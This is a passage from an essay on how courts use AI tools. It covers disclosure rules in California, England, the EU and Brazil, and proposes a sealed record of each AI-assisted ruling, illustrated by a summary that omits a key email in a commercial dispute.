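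In another respect, the final rule is stricter than the draft. Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that the draft applied only to courts that expressly permitted AI, so a court that said nothing would have needed no policy. The final version covers every court that does not prohibit AI. CalMatters found that a majority of the state's superior courts had policies by May 2026. About a dozen of the 51 courts that answered its requests said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

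### Should parties know?

The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot contest what they do not know about. They are also the people most likely to notice an omission. If the bakery's lawyer learns that a program prepared the chronology, she can ask for a copy and see at once that the email is missing. Otherwise, she may assume the judge read the email and found it unimportant, and argue the wrong point on appeal.

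Witnesses in England may soon have to disclose more about their use of AI than judges do. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, wants a declaration when AI has helped to prepare a witness statement or expert report. The guidance from the Judiciary of England and Wales does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The difference arises because a witness statement is evidence, and it loses value if the words are not the witness's own, while a judge gives reasons that the parties can examine and appeal whoever did the research. However, published reasons do not show which documents a summary left out.

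One argument against disclosure compares AI summaries to law clerks' notes. Judges do not show these notes to the parties, partly so that a clerk can suggest a bad idea or point out a weakness without starting a dispute. If parties could demand every AI summary, they might use their appeals to argue about how the judge worked instead of whether the ruling was right. California's task force also feared that an AI label would suggest a document was unreliable or that no person had worked on it. One superior court warned that disclosure could be a burden and discourage appropriate uses of AI.

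Some uses are so minor that a party would learn almost nothing from a notice. In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg quotes Birss as saying he gives Copilot his finished judgments and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He then decides what to change. As legal databases and word processors add AI features, a rule requiring disclosure of every use would put the same sentence on nearly every ruling, and lawyers would stop reading it.

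The comparison with law clerks justifies keeping notes private, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the use of an AI tool. Everyone knows that judges have clerks, and a clerk reads only one judge's files. A party in Los Angeles cannot find out whether a program has condensed the evidence in its case, or whether that program has a known fault. Courts could require notice when AI has selected or summarised evidence or drafted reasons, but not when it has only checked grammar or consistency. They could also give both sides the AI chronology before the hearing while keeping the legal analysis private. This would reveal little about the judge's thinking and would let the parties, who know the file best, correct errors in the chronology.

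Other rules go further than California's. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, courts will have to inform people when a high-risk AI system helps to make decisions about them. This duty protects natural persons, so a company might not benefit. Under the Council of Europe's charter, parties would learn of any earlier AI processing of their case and could object. Under Article 19 of Brazil's resolution, the judge chooses whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically.

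Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a May speech that courts should write procedural rules for AI in advance instead of responding piecemeal as they did when they went digital. Disclosure is a good place to start, because a party cannot challenge a chronology it never knew about.

### Results and records afterwards

Published evaluations can help other courts avoid buying a tool that doesn't work. Québec's evaluation is still the best example, because the court published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. A useful report would state the task, the model version, the number of files, the false statements and omissions that reviewers found, and the hours they spent checking, even if it also included a satisfaction survey.

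An appeal court needs to find out only what happened in one case. It cannot do so by running the program again, because the vendor may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give a different answer to the same request. The court that used the program therefore has to save the original output.

It also has to save the material the output came from. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes a problem in English family cases, where social workers use an AI tool to record and transcribe their notes but the original audio is not kept. If a parent disputes a sentence months later, nobody can check it against the recording. A tribunal that deletes its recording after producing an AI transcript would create the same problem for an appeal.

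The court could save all this in a sealed record with the case file and let appeal judges open it if a party gives a specific reason, such as an important exhibit that the ruling ignores. The party would not first have to prove that AI caused the mistake, which is nearly impossible without the record. None of the courts testing AI assistants appears to have adopted such a record for individual rulings.

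### The record for one ruling

In the oven dispute, assume that the court uses AI to prepare a chronology and a summary of the evidence, but not to draft the ruling. The file has 23 documents and 140 pages. The program fills in most of the record automatically:

| Item | Entered by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Program | Chronology and summary for the supplier's motion, 2 November, 9:14 |
| Tool | Program | Product version 4.2, exact model version, court instructions dated 1 October |
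| Documents received | Program | 23 documents, 140 pages, all readable |
| Sources shown | Program | Contract, delivery note, owner's statement, bakery's letter, manager's statement, with page numbers |
| Original output | Program | Unedited copy of both texts |
| Accuracy check | Research attorney | Opened all five sources in 15 minutes, found no misquotation |
| Omission check | Research attorney | Read all 140 pages in 3.5 hours, found the supplier's email of 12 March missing and added it |
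| Error report | Research attorney | Reported the omission to the court's AI group on 2 November |
| Judge's reading | Judge | Contract clause, email, both sworn statements |
| Ruling | Judge | Wrote the reasons without AI, denied the motion, approved the final version on 12 November |

Both sides receive the corrected chronology before the hearing, with a notice that AI helped prepare it and that a research attorney checked it against the whole file. The rest of the record stays sealed.

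Suppose the research attorney skipped the omission check, the judge relied on the summary, and the bakery lost. On appeal, the bakery points out that the ruling never mentions the email. This objection is specific enough for the appeal judges to check the record. They see that the program received the email but did not cite it, and that neither the research attorney nor the judge recorded reading it. They can then decide whether the case should have gone to trial because of the email.

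The record also helps the court find the cause of the omission. If the program had received only 22 documents, that would probably mean somebody failed to upload the email, and staff should look for other incomplete files. An unreadable page would suggest a scanning problem. Here the program received a readable email and left it out, so the court should test version 4.2 on other files in which one short message matters.

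Entries that people make are less reliable than automatic ones. A research attorney in a hurry can write "read all 140 pages" after skimming 40, and a judge can open an exhibit without taking it in. The court could have a second attorney repeat the omission check on one file in twenty, chosen at random after the ruling. If the second attorney keeps finding emails the first missed, the court should reopen the affected cases while the parties can still benefit.
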